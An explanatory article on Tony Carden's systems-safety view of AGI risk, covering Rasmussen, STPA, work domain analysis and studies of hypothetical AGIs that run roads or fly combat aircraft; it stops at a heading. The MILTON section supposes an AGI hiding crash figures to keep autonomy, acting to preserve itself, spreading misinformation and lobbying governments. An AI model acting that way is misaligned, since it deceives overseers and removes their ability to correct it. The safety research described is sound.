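# Tony Carden on managing AGI risk as a problem of sociotechnical systems

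## Who is Tony Carden, and what does he argue about AGI risk?

Tony Carden is an Australian ergonomist who specialises in the design of safety regulation. Since 2019 he has written, mostly with others, about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform the full range of human intellectual tasks. He argues that giving AI systems the right goals and placing legal limits on their owners are both essential but not sufficient, because some of the danger will come from how AI interacts with the people, organisations and rules around it.

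The idea comes from human factors and ergonomics (HFE), the discipline that designs work, tools and organisations around human abilities, safety and wellbeing. Carden's branch of HFE studies sociotechnical systems, such as hospitals and transport networks, in which people, technologies, organisations and rules together produce an outcome.

Roads are a familiar example of a system whose risks can't all be traced to one driver or car. About 1,300 people die on Australian roads each year, according to the Australasian College of Road Safety's *Open Letter to Australian Parliament on Road Safety* (2025). Suppose a navigation app starts sending commuters off a jammed highway and down a street beside a school. The app works as its makers intended, the drivers keep to the speed limit, the council set that limit sensibly for a quiet street, and the school put its crossing where local traffic made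 it safe. An inspector who checked each of these separately would find no fault, but the children would be in more danger than they were a month earlier. HFE researchers call this an emergent risk, meaning one that comes from interactions between parts of a system and can't be found by examining each part alone.

This way of thinking changes what counts as a remedy. The review *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* concluded that ergonomics must look beyond individual mistakes to the failure of whole systems. *Designing System Reforms* (2016) describes advocates of systems thinking as preferring to reform the system rather than fix its "broken components". On the school street, that might mean giving the council a say over where the app sends traffic instead of giving drivers more training.

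### From outdoor safety to AI

Carden came to AI from outdoor recreation. Viristar, a company that trains outdoor-safety managers, credits him in its article *The Influence of Regulatory Regimes on Outdoor Risk Management* with over 20 years in led outdoor activities, such as taking school groups and paying clients hiking, canoeing or climbing. His work in both fields concerns sociotechnical systems. In *Not as simple as it looks*, he compared a typical led outdoor activity operation with the established features of complex and sociotechnical systems and found that it qualified as both.

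Carden did his doctorate at the University of the Sunshine Coast, in Queensland, under Paul Salmon, a professor of human factors who has since led much of the AGI research Carden has co-authored. His doctoral research, *Regulating safety in adventure activities* (Carden, 2019), applied cognitive work analysis to the design of regulation. Cognitive work analysis is a family of methods for describing what a work system makes possible and what constrains it. Carden was still publishing from the university in 2021, but by April 2023 he was affiliated with WorkSafe Victoria, the state's workplace safety regulator. That month, *Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023), which he co-authored, presented a study of an imagined combat aircraft controlled by AGI. A journal article from later that year gives his title at WorkSafe as Principal Ergonomist. He may have moved since.

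### Two joint papers

His first piece on AGI was *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (Salmon, Hancock and Carden, 2019), published in The Conversation, a website where academics explain their research to the public. The three argued that an AGI would not need malice to do terrible harm. For example, a system tasked with preventing HIV might decide to kill everyone who carries the virus. Many of the controls that restrain people rely on consciousness, emotion and moral values, and an AGI could cause harm without any of these.

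They therefore called for new risk controls. In this literature, a risk control is any measure that prevents or limits harm, such as a design feature, law, procedure or training course. The term is broader than "AI control", which is the name of a technical research programme. They wanted some controls to act on the designers and developers of AGI, and others to be built into the AGI itself as decision rules, morals or "common sense". The rest would be part of the wider system in which the AGI operates, including regulation, codes of practice, monitoring and infrastructure.

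They also sketched a way to find missing controls. Analysts model the controls that a system already has, add the likely behaviour of an AGI, and look for safety risks. They then design new controls and run the model again to see whether the risks are gone. The article reports no results, and the method depends on how well anyone can guess the likely behaviour of a machine that does not exist. The three categories later became the framework for a three-year project funded by the Australian Research Council. The University of the Sunshine Coast's *Managing the risks posed by artificial general intelligence* describes the project as an effort to design and test controls in each category.

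In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) used a fictional AGI as their test case. MIT professor Max Tegmark invented the system, called Prometheus, for his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and the story also appeared in the magazine *Nautilus* as *The Last Invention of Man*. In the story, a group called the Omega Team pursues general AI while the rest of its company earns money from narrow AI, which performs specific tasks. Salmon and colleagues considered what each of fifteen categories of human factors and ergonomics (HFE) methods could contribute to a system like Prometheus. They concluded that HFE can and should contribute to the design of AGI, and that this work has to begin immediately.

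Since nobody has built an AGI, a fictional one is useful because it gives analysts something definite to discuss. It cannot show that analysts using these methods would catch what a real AGI does. The paper is best read as suggesting where the discipline might help. It has three authors, and outsiders cannot tell which parts are Carden's.

### Carden's own answers

In the next paper, *Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* by Salmon, Baber and colleagues, ten HFE researchers each answered the same questions in 2023. The questions covered the main risks of AGI, which HFE concepts are critical while people develop, introduce and operate it, and how HFE can help make it safe, ethical and usable. The researchers wrote independently, with an unenforced guideline of 500 words in total per person. Salmon collated the replies and wrote the introduction and summary, and the group permitted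 only minor changes to the originals, such as correcting typing errors. In his introduction, Salmon conceded that little published work yet demonstrated how HFE can influence the design of AGI.

Carden's answers, roughly 500 words in total, are his main statement on AGI under his name alone. In them he makes a fairly continuous argument.

Carden begins by observing that language models such as ChatGPT and image generators such as DALL-E 2 were already affecting education, advertising, the arts and law. He infers that controlling the present and future risks of AI requires many disciplines. He cites a legal paper on regulating these tools as evidence of their growing sophistication. He gives no source for the list of sectors, though few readers in 2023 would have disputed it. His inference is weaker than his premise, because people in the affected fields have a stake in the technology but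 do not necessarily know how to make it safer. He has to show in the rest of his argument that they do.

Carden also says that efforts to control AI risk remain mainly within computer science, led by developers "who stand to profit from AI development". The only source he cites for this is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had set out the company's plans for AGI earlier that year. Altman's text is good evidence that a leading developer wants to build AGI, but it is not a survey of who does safety research. Carden gives no figures on how that work is divided between companies, universities and governments.

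Carden could have drawn better support from his own field. Viristar reports that one of his principles for regulating outdoor activities is that a regulatory system should avoid relying on self-regulation. He based it partly on the work of Neil Gunningham, a scholar of regulation, who found that industries left purely to themselves rarely meet social objectives because private and public interests diverge. Gunningham's evidence comes from other industries and may not carry over to AI, but unlike the Altman citation, it bears on whether people who profit from a hazard should lead the effort to control it.

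Carden's first answer about the risks is mostly conventional. He says AGI could cause catastrophic or existential harm because its values diverge from human ones or because people use it maliciously, citing Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI. He adds, without a source, that recursive self-improvement, in which an AGI uses each gain in capability to improve itself further, would probably magnify the danger. He also expects AGI to evolve from existing AI and so inherit its problems, including biased training data, lost jobs and the concentration of wealth among the owners of AI systems.

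He then says that others have neglected one category of risk, "the potential hazards that could arise during the early stages of AGI development". His answer includes no example of these hazards, no evidence that others have neglected them, and no indication of when the early stages begin or end. The category is also missing from the table that summarises each author's list of risks.

He may mean the period before AGI exists, while companies train and test candidates for it. Salmon suggests in the introduction that the world has arguably entered the early stages of designing AGI already. Or he may mean the hazards of systems already in use that have many abilities but not yet the full human range. The second reading fits the rest of his answers better, though he only hints at it. It would make the category important, because those systems would be changing workplaces and institutions well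 before anyone agreed to call them AGI.

### Why a gradual path matters to him

In his second answer, Carden says that narrow AI solves complex problems in one domain, while AGI would solve them in as many domains as humans can. He thinks the path from one to the other is "likely to be progressive, not instant", but cites nothing for this forecast. Much of his argument depends on it, because a gradual path gives analysts time to model how an AI system interacts with the other elements of a sociotechnical system, identify the effects and new elements that emerge, and assess the resulting risks. They can repeat this each time the AI gains a function, and should then include whatever emerged from the earlier functions.

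That last requirement is the most interesting thing in his answers, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to summarise referral letters. The summaries are good, so doctors stop reading the letters. A year later, the hospital lets the same system rank patients on the waiting list. An assessor who tests only the new function will ask how often the AI ranks patients wrongly. Under Carden's procedure, the assessor would also consider that the summaries led doctors to stop reading the letters. A doctor who still read them might have noticed that an urgent patient was far down the list, so the same error rate is more dangerous in this hospital than in one where doctors still read the letters.

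His own remark about recursive self-improvement is in tension with this. If an AGI improves itself quickly, new abilities could arrive before anyone has finished analyzing the last ones. He seems to expect a heavy workload, since he proposes using computing power, including AI systems, to handle the volume of analysis. He does not discuss what happens if the path is abrupt.

He also oversells his discipline. He writes that HFE is "unlike other sciences" in recognising that outcomes in sociotechnical systems emerge from interactions. Yet he recommends agent-based modelling, which simulates many individual actors to see what their interactions produce, and the source he cites for it is a general article on simulating human systems, from outside ergonomics. His argument requires only that HFE has practical methods for finding such interactions and that AI developers seldom use them, although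 he gives no evidence for the second point either.

His third answer is that HFE practitioners should use those methods in collaboration with other sciences and institutions, and build sociotechnical principles into the foundations of AGI systems and the design of many of the elements that will surround them. He wants them to combine several methods, some new and some adapted. The works he cites describe these methods but do not test them on AGI.

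### Essential but insufficient

Carden writes that research on risk control concentrates on value alignment, which tries to make an AI system's goals and behaviour accord with human values or intentions, and on legal constraints on the systems' owners. He argues that both are essential but insufficient, because increasingly general AI will have effects so widespread and complex that scientific and other institutions must all take part in controlling the risk. He makes this claim, which is central to his position, in one sentence, without a citation or worked example.

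The school street shows how he could be right. The app did what its users intended and its owner broke no law, yet a danger still arose that neither alignment nor a limit on the owner would have prevented. But an example like this cannot show how much of the total risk from AGI is of this kind. The gap Carden identifies is real but small if nearly all the risk comes from systems whose goals diverge from ours, and large if aligned systems with law-abiding owners can still do great damage once millions of people and organisations come to depend on them. He does not try to compare these two sources of risk.

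Carden, a specialist in regulation, finds constraints "on system owners" insufficient, but he is not dismissing law. In 2019 he and his co-authors asked for regulation and codes of practice across the wider system. These positions are consistent if his complaint is that rules for AI companies do not reach the hospital that buys the product or the professional body that decides how doctors may use it.

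Carden ends by writing that estimates of the time until AGI "continue to shorten", citing a statement by the AI company Anthropic and a forecasting question on the website Metaculus. He also says, without citing a source, that the expected benefits are attracting enormous investment from powerful actors who are determined to build AGI. He concludes that eliminating the risks "seems therefore impossible" and that mitigating them is essential.

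The "therefore" rests on a political judgement. Carden argues that too many powerful people want AGI for anyone to prevent the attempt, and he treats prevention as the only way to eliminate the risk. He does not show that AGI could never be safe. Nor does he consider whether governments could delay the attempt, although an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments had appeared that spring and Salmon discusses it in the same paper. Carden expects the risks of AGI to include existential ones, but he does not say how much risk would be tolerable after mitigation. Safety regulators in Commonwealth countries often ask organisations to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". As Viristar points out, that phrase leaves open what is reasonable, which is hard to decide even for a canoeing trip.

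## How do systems safety methods turn a view of the whole system into specific controls?

In his 2023 answers, Carden names several methods for studying an AI system together with its surroundings, but he does not explain how an analyst uses a picture of the whole system to decide what particular people should do. Safety researchers were working on that problem long before anyone took it up for AI, mostly in industries such as chemicals, shipping and aviation.

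### Rasmussen's levels

Much of this work builds on Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. He began with control systems for hazardous plants. Accident records then led him to study the operators, and later the managers who set their working conditions and the lawmakers who set limits on managers. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) puts all of them in one diagram, with government at the top, followed by regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, its staff and the hazardous work itself.

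Decisions pass down through these levels. A government makes a law, a regulator turns it into rules for a type of workplace, a company writes a policy, managers make plans and staff act on them. Information passes up as work logs, incident reports, safety reviews and, near the top, public opinion. Rasmussen treated this as a control system, in which people at each level adjust their decisions to what they learn from below. He wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel," so a minister can't correct a danger that never appears in a report.

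Rasmussen also explained why a system that starts out safe may become unsafe. People have a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs and tend to use it to save effort, while their managers push them to save money. He pictured work as moving within a space with three boundaries. The company goes broke if work crosses the first, the workload becomes unbearable if it crosses the second, and the work becomes unsafe if it crosses the third. Pressure to avoid bankruptcy and overwork moves people towards the safety boundary.

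His main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, the harbours, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable had each tried to cut costs in their own area, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. Extra safeguards can hide this kind of drift, because someone who neglects one of a plant's three layers of protection sees no consequences and neglects it again.

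Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could solve the problem, since they work only while someone keeps up the pressure. Wider safety margins also lose their effect, because people adapt and use up the extra room. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them learn to cope near it. For each hazard, analysts should identify everyone whose decisions affect it, then find out what those people are trying to achieve, what they can control and what they know. Analysts then know where to look, but they still lack a procedure for finding specific faults.

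### STAMP and STPA

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson proposed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which explains accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints. A constraint is a limit on what the system may do, such as "aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart". A controller, which can be a person, a computer or an organisation, enforces the constraint by issuing commands. It chooses commands using its picture of the current situation, which Leveson calls a process model, and relies on feedback to keep that picture accurate.

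*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates this with the loss of a Mars lander. The craft's legs vibrated as they unfolded, and its sensors registered the vibration as a touchdown. The software then shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. No part had broken, and the software worked as programmed. The command was wrong because misleading feedback had made the process model wrong.

STAMP also covers the levels above the machinery, such as management and government inspection. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, applies it to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were warming up reactors with a chemical that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. When the pressure rose, a protective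 device closed as designed to keep liquid out of the exhaust system, but this also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. Managers had not trained the operators for start-up, and government inspectors had mostly checked that the company had the right documents. One control Leveson suggests is an indicator that warns the company whenever the catalyst changes.

STAMP is a theory of accidents, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method that applies it before an accident happens. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides STPA into four steps.

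1. **Define losses and hazards.** Stakeholders say which losses they will not accept, such as a death or a leak of private data. The analyst then lists hazards, meaning states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Turning each hazard around gives a safety constraint.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The diagram shows who or what controls each process, which commands they can give and what feedback they receive.
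3. **Find unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when someone needs it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or keep it up too long.
4. **Trace how each could occur.** The analyst looks for causes such as bad feedback, a false process model, a design error or a safe command that nobody carries out.

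Leveson and Thomas say that the four types in the third step are provably complete, so every unsafe command fits at least one of them. The analyst may still fail to think of the circumstances that make a command unsafe. The fourth step is less mechanical than the third. Thomas (2025) offers a more formal procedure for it in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, partly because new practitioners may get stuck there.

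### Work domain analysis and Carden's research on regulation

For his doctorate, Carden used a different family of methods called cognitive work analysis (CWA), which begins with work domain analysis (WDA). Naikar's *Cognitive Work Analysis* describes uses of CWA ranging from designing computer displays to designing teams and organisations.

WDA produces a map with five levels, called an abstraction hierarchy. The top level contains the system's purposes, and the next contains the values and measures people use to judge whether it is achieving them. Below these are the functions the system must perform, the processes that its objects make possible, and the objects themselves. For a licensing scheme for canoe guides, the purpose might be safe trips, measured by injuries per thousand outings. The function would be to make sure that guides are competent, the process would be testing them, and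 the object would be a licence. Reading down the map shows how the system achieves something, and reading up shows why each part exists. If no path leads from a purpose down to an object, nobody has the means to achieve that purpose.

STPA starts with what could go wrong and who gives the commands, while WDA starts with what the system is for. WDA can therefore reveal conflicts between purposes, and purposes that nobody measures, even when no single command looks dangerous.

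Carden used WDA to examine rules as if they were equipment. In *Setting the standard*, Carden and Salmon analysed Victoria's Adventure Activity Standards and found weaknesses and possible improvements. The standards had become a model for other Australian states, although they had been developed without systematic rigour. In *Sociotechnical systems as a framework for regulatory system design and evaluation*, Carden, Goode and colleagues (2019) then mapped a new set of adventure activity regulations. The regulations were meant to ensure safe activities, but the map suggested that their functions and objects did not fully support that purpose.

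Carden next looked at all of Victoria's rules for led outdoor activities together. In *Work Domain Analysis of a Regulatory System to Support System Redesign*, Carden, Goode and Salmon (2018) modelled a loose collection of rules and agencies, then used the model in interviews to help experts identify problems. *Structural reform of safety regulation for led outdoor activities* (Carden, 2018) describes a later workshop in which activity providers and representatives of the main regulatory schemes used the model to come up with reforms.

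The most concrete results come from *Simplifying safety standards* (Carden, Goode and Salmon, 2021). The researchers analysed a draft structure for an Australian safety standard and found too many requirements, confusion about which were mandatory, a lack of educational material and no reliable way to measure whether the system was working. They designed an "ideal" structure to fix these faults. The standard's developers accepted some of the key recommendations and rejected others.

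These studies show that WDA can find gaps in real regulations and that officials will act on some of the findings. The studies assess how well rules fit together, but they don't show that better-organised rules prevent injuries. Carden acknowledged in his thesis that there is little evidence about which ways of regulating outdoor activities work better than others, if any do.

After mapping a system, designers still have to decide what to change. Read, Salmon and Lenne surveyed users of CWA for *Cognitive work analysis and design* and found no typical way of using its results in design. More than half wanted an additional method to help with this. Read, Salmon and Goode offer one in *A sociotechnical design toolkit*, and designers have used it for led outdoor activities and road safety. Read and colleagues judge it useful based on feedback from participants.

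### An invented example: scheduling operating theatres

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI agent schedules the operating theatres. It books patients, postpones operations and holds one theatre open for emergencies. A theatre manager supervises the agent, executives set its targets, and a health regulator inspects the hospital.

An analyst using STPA starts by naming the loss to prevent, here death or avoidable harm to a patient. Two hazards could lead to it: a patient waits longer than their condition allows, or a patient goes into surgery without the staff, equipment or recovery bed they need. The analyst then draws the control structure. Executives pass down targets, the agent passes schedules to the staff, and patient records and bed counts come back as feedback. With three control actions and four types of failure, the analyst has twelve cases to examine.

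| Control action | Not given when needed | Given when harmful | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a patient | An urgent patient gets no slot | The theatre lacks the equipment for the operation | The operation comes before essential test results | Not applicable |
| Postpone an operation | Surgery goes ahead with no intensive care bed free | The patient's condition is getting worse | The order arrives after the anaesthetic | Not applicable |
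| Hold a theatre for emergencies | No theatre is free when an emergency arrives | The agent holds the only heart theatre while a heart patient waits | The hold starts after the evening's emergencies begin | The agent releases the theatre while emergencies are still likely |

Two cases do not apply because booking and postponing are single commands with no duration. The other ten are a starting point, since one cell may contain several unsafe actions. For example, the agent booking too short a slot also belongs under "given when harmful".

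The agent might postpone the patient's operation while her condition is getting worse because it ranks patients by the urgency rating on their referral, and hers is six weeks old. A nurse has recorded her deterioration in ward notes, but the agent does not receive them. As with the Mars lander, a faulty picture of the situation has produced a bad command. The designer could block any postponement unless a clinician has confirmed the patient's rating in the past two days. The regulator could require hospitals to report harm that follows an automated postponement, so that other hospitals with the same product hear about it. Ward staff could be responsible for updating the rating, and surgeons could have the authority to reverse the agent's decision. Rasmussen's drift could affect these controls too. Busy clinicians may start confirming ratings without seeing the patient, so the hospital would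 need to check a sample of confirmations.

Early release of the emergency theatre would develop more slowly. Suppose the executives want full theatres and give the agent a target for hours of theatre use. One evening the agent releases the emergency theatre for routine surgery two hours early, and no emergency arrives. The figures improve, nobody complains, and early release becomes normal. Later, a patient with a ruptured artery arrives when every theatre is occupied.

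Here the designer could move the power to release the theatre from the agent to the duty anaesthetist, who would record every early release and every emergency patient who had to wait. The designer could also show managers how many hours each week the hospital had no theatre free, which would make Rasmussen's boundary visible before anyone was hurt. Carden's work on outdoor activities offers some guidance for the regulator. Viristar lists among his principles that regulation should mainly influence management and avoid overspecification. A rule based on these principles would require executives to show that emergency patients can reach a theatre within a set time, and let the hospital decide how its software achieves this.

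A WDA of the same hospital could reveal a risk that the table misses. One of the hospital's purposes is to train surgeons. Suppose the agent gives difficult operations to the fastest surgeons because this shortens the waiting list. Each booking is safe on the day, but in ten years the hospital will have too few surgeons who can do those operations. An analyst using STPA would catch this only if someone had listed a shortage of trained surgeons among the losses. A WDA map shows training as a purpose, and the analyst can see that none of the agent's targets measure it. The executives could then reserve a share of difficult operations for trainees.

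### Which methods do Carden and Salmon recommend?

Carden named CWA, Net-HARMS and agent-based modelling in his 2023 answers, but not STPA. Salmon recommended STPA in the same set of answers, along with CWA, Net-HARMS and other methods.

Net-HARMS, which Salmon helped to develop, begins with a map of linked tasks. Analysts identify what could go wrong in each task, then ask what new risks arise when that problem interacts with connected tasks. In the invented hospital, a nurse's late update to a patient's rating creates one risk. If the agent has meanwhile given the patient's slot to someone else, the late update creates a second risk, because correcting the rating no longer gets the patient into surgery. This method fits Carden's demand that each new assessment include whatever emerged from an AI system's earlier functions.

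Agent-based modelling adds change over time by simulating interacting individuals. Simulated surgeons might follow a rule to copy whatever gets their colleagues' patients treated sooner. If a few discover that marking patients "urgent" works, others copy them, and soon the label no longer shows who needs treatment first. The modeller never programmed that outcome directly. The result is only as reliable as the rules, though, and real surgeons might behave differently.

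### Are these methods too slow for AGI?

McLean, another of the ten researchers who answered the 2023 questions, pointed out that most methods in his own field, HFE, produce static pictures and are often slow to apply, whereas an AGI may learn and improve itself quickly. He also argued that methods based on hierarchies, such as STAMP, may not suit future systems that work more like networks. He wanted HFE methods to become more dynamic and to use computer simulation.

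There is some evidence that STPA is quicker than its reputation suggests. Leveson describes a comparison at a fertiliser plant with HAZOP, an older method in which a team asks what would happen if flows, pressures and other conditions departed from the design. The STPA team was less than half the size and had less than half the time. It identified causes of a real fire that the HAZOP team had missed, even though the HAZOP team had recommended 436 actions. But the comparison covers only one plant, and Leveson, who invented STPA, says there have been very few scientific comparisons. STPA may also still be too slow for AGI, because an AGI system, unlike a fertiliser plant, could acquire new abilities while the team is studying it.

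McLean's point about hierarchy is harder to answer. STPA allows several controllers to share one process, so its diagrams need not look like a simple chain of command, but analysts must still be able to say who controls what. If scheduling agents at five hospitals started trading theatre slots with one another and no one had authority over the trades, STPA could reveal that a controller was missing, but it would offer less help in predicting what the agents would do. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, likewise acknowledge that their work does not yet fully cover systems with multiple AI agents, AI that modifies itself or systems with no single controller. They also leave open whether their framework can be applied to AGI.

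Carden proposes combining several models and having computers, including AI systems, do most of the analysis, which answers part of the objection. Agent-based models are dynamic and need no hierarchy, and Net-HARMS follows links between tasks rather than lines of authority. AI could also take over much of the routine work. A hospital group with 40 agents that can each take 25 kinds of action would have 4,000 cases to examine under STPA, far more than a small team could examine between software updates. An AI system could draft all the analyses quickly and redo them after every update.

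The AI could not do this analysis well without facts that are often not in any database. The analysis of the postponed operation depended on knowing that nurses record deterioration in notes the agent does not receive. Someone has to learn these facts by watching people work or talking to them, as Carden did with outdoor activity providers and regulators. Someone also has to check the AI's output, which is difficult because the most serious error would be a danger it left out. Carden does not explain how to do this, or what analysts should do when their models disagree.

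Much of the delay would also remain even if analysis were faster, because people still have to adopt the controls. Rasmussen observed that technology changes faster than management, and that legislation changes more slowly still. He noted that US regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules. He thought laws could partly fix this if they set a general duty and left the details to companies, and Carden recommends a similar approach for outdoor activities. Such laws would let a hospital change its controls without waiting for new legislation, but the regulator would need to understand the hospital's AI well enough to tell whether the new controls worked.

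## What have these methods found when applied to AGI and advanced AI?

Carden has helped to analyse two hypothetical AGI systems in detail, one that runs a road network and one that flies a combat aircraft. In each case he and seven colleagues first built an envisioned world, a description of a future system detailed enough for analysts to study, and then searched it for risks. The same eight people wrote every paper on both systems, so neither study is an independent check on the other. Carden and four of these colleagues had already written a lighter piece in December 2020 about how an AI called "SantaNet" might destroy the world. The University of the Sunshine Coast lists it among its AGI project's publications.

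### An AGI that runs the roads

McLean, King and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, imagined a government-owned AGI called MILTON (Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network) that manages the roads of one Australian state around 2050. It controls self-driving vehicles, electronic signs, smart infrastructure and surveillance systems, on roads still shared by human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Its goals are to make the roads safer, more efficient, cleaner and economically sustainable. The team chose 2050 to fit expert forecasts published in 2016, although Carden wrote in 2023 that such estimates were getting shorter.

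The team designed MILTON in three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which of today's road functions an AGI could take over. In the second and third, they drew a WDA map of the future system, using their own experience of road safety and a STAMP model of who controls what on Australian roads today. Six of the eight team members, including Carden, then met in person for two days to turn this material into networks, which the other two members reviewed.

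The team built the networks using EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork). The task network shows five main tasks and how they depend on each other. The social network shows the 33 agents that do the work, including MILTON, the police, insurers and phone apps. The information network shows the 41 kinds of information these agents need.

EAST Broken Links (EAST-BL) uses this description to assess risk. The analyst takes one link, lists the information it carries, and asks what would happen if each item failed to arrive. MILTON's link to the state government, for example, carries data on crashes, environmental damage and costs. Without the crash data, the government may miss a new kind of collision between self-driving cars and leave its safety policy unchanged. It also can't manage environmental damage without the environmental data, or budget well without the cost data. These risks illustrate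 Rasmussen's point that a control system can't perform better than its measuring channel.

McLean broke the links, Salmon checked the results, and the other authors reviewed them. Carden therefore helped build the model and approve the findings, but did not do the main analysis. The group identified 363 risks.

| What the risk affects | From broken task links | From broken social links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
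| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | none reported | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Human control of MILTON | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| MILTON's self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **All risks** | **141** | **222** | **363** |

The categories add up to more than 363 because one failure can do several kinds of harm.

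Most of the list concerns ordinary problems with information. Bus companies plan slow routes if they don't hear about congestion, and carmakers can't design cars that protect people better without injury data. McLean and colleagues concede that it may seem obvious that missing data would make MILTON perform worse, but reply that earlier research on AGI risk seldom considered what an AGI would need to know to do a particular job. They also give the present-day example of police crash reports, which often serve legal purposes more than crash prevention, a problem a government could fix now.

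The authors describe the threat to MILTON's learning as a core finding. They sorted the risks by whether the lost information would hold back improvements to MILTON, to the roads, or to both, and the three groups total 362 of the 363 risks. Losing information nearly always makes it harder to learn, so knowing that a risk threatens learning can't help anyone decide which risk to deal with first.

### Risks beyond MILTON's goals

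The 21 risks to human control are closer to what people usually fear from AGI. Most of the paper's examples involve information that doesn't get from MILTON to its human controllers. If they don't receive its plans, they can't stop a harmful one. If they don't receive its reasons, they may come to mistrust it and miss out on real improvements. The information could go missing by accident, or MILTON could withhold it. The authors suggest that it might hide rising crash figures to avoid losing some of its autonomy. In another example, managers don't give MILTON its objectives, so it chooses its own.

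They found only three risks of self-preservation. To explain why a traffic system might protect itself, they cite Nick Bostrom's argument that almost any sufficiently intelligent agent would try to avoid being turned off, because staying on helps it achieve whatever goal it has.

Seventy-three of the risks could damage MILTON's public relations, a problem that the team writes earlier AGI research had not identified. If the public can't see how MILTON performs or what it costs, people may distrust it until the government removes it. In the team's model, humans monitor only one of the five main tasks, the management of MILTON itself. This creates a conflict of interest, because MILTON would run its own public relations unsupervised and the public would judge it on evidence it had supplied.

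In some of the worst scenarios in the paper, every message arrives as intended. MILTON has no direct connection to cyclists, motorcyclists or pedestrians, so it would have to influence them through the media and phone apps. The authors suggest that it might spread misinformation to get human drivers off the roads, lobby governments, or influence insurers to raise premiums on cars it doesn't control. It might also recommend abolishing the road system because roads kill too many people. An analyst who only asks what happens when information goes missing would not find these scenarios. The authors reached them by looking at the shape of the network and speculating.

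This is awkward for a study of emergent risk. Every message arrived in the school street example described earlier, and EAST-BL has no step that would reliably catch such a case. The team also analysed only MILTON's own links, leaving out those between, say, drivers and self-driving cars. They had apparently drawn many of these, because the social network contains 546 links and MILTON could account for at most 64 of them. They acknowledge that this kept them from finding further emergent risks, and that their list is only a subset of the possible ones. They also left out the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet.

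### Controls for MILTON

McLean and colleagues want developers to train such a system on complete and varied data, give it common-sense knowledge, and make it cope with missing information. They also want people to check its reasoning, and they propose minimum and maximum priorities for its goals so that it can't, for instance, abandon safety to reduce congestion.

Their most ambitious proposal is to give the human controllers access to MILTON's "mind", including its data, simulations and plans. The controllers would need a way to inspect the system directly, because a display that MILTON filled in itself would be least reliable when MILTON had something to hide. The researchers treat this as a new area of study.

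The paper calls for "a diverse set of systemic controls", but nearly all its proposals would change the AGI, its training or the way its operators supervise it. They give little role to the police, insurers and regulators in its own network. An independent agency, for example, could make up for the broken link to the state government by collecting crash data itself, so that ministers wouldn't have to rely on MILTON to report its own failures. Carden's background in regulation seems ideal for working out such controls, but the paper leaves most of that work to future research.

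### The combat aircraft

The aircraft study was published in stages. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) presented the first results in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* at a conference in October 2022, when Carden was already at WorkSafe Victoria. They had used one method, WDA Broken Nodes (WDA-BN). By April 2023, when Read and colleagues published a three-page paper, the team had applied three methods. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) used WDA-BN and EAST-BL in the journal article, *When tomorrow comes*, and sorted the risks into five categories. The conference papers are best treated as early reports on the study in the journal article rather than as extra evidence, because all three papers share the same authors, type of aircraft and approach.

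In WDA-BN, the analyst supposes that one element fails in the map of the system's purposes, values, functions and objects, and works out what follows. In an invented map of the aircraft, "protect civilians" might appear among the values and "select targets" among the functions. If that value fails, the aircraft's cameras, radio and weapons still work and it selects targets as efficiently as before, but it considers only the mission and gives no weight to civilian lives. WDA-BN can therefore find a kind of danger that EAST-BL is likely to miss, which supports Carden's advice to combine methods.

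Both conference papers conclude that the most critical risks arise when the AGI pursues its goals at the expense of other values or becomes too intelligent for people to manage, and that poor performance matters less. The journal article calls these goal alignment risks and super-intelligence risks. Its other three categories are sub-optimal performance, over-control and enfeeblement. AI researchers generally use "enfeeblement" to mean that people lose abilities as they come to depend on machines.

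Salmon and colleagues think existing defence design processes can manage most of the performance risks, but they write that conventional safety management has never encountered goal alignment or super-intelligence risks. No safety manager has had to supervise something far cleverer than every human, but the goal alignment problem seems more familiar. In Rasmussen's account of the ferry disaster, people met their own targets at the expense of safety, a pattern a safety manager would recognise. The new problem may be that the usual remedies stop working. A manager who cuts corners can feel guilty or fear prison, but Carden and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that an AGI may not.

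For the four categories other than performance, the authors call for new controls in the same three groups that Salmon, Hancock and Carden proposed in 2019: controls on developers, controls within the AGI and controls in the wider system. The aircraft study gives analysts more risks to assign to each group, but it is not independent evidence that the grouping is right or that any of the controls would work.

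### Can anyone check the results?

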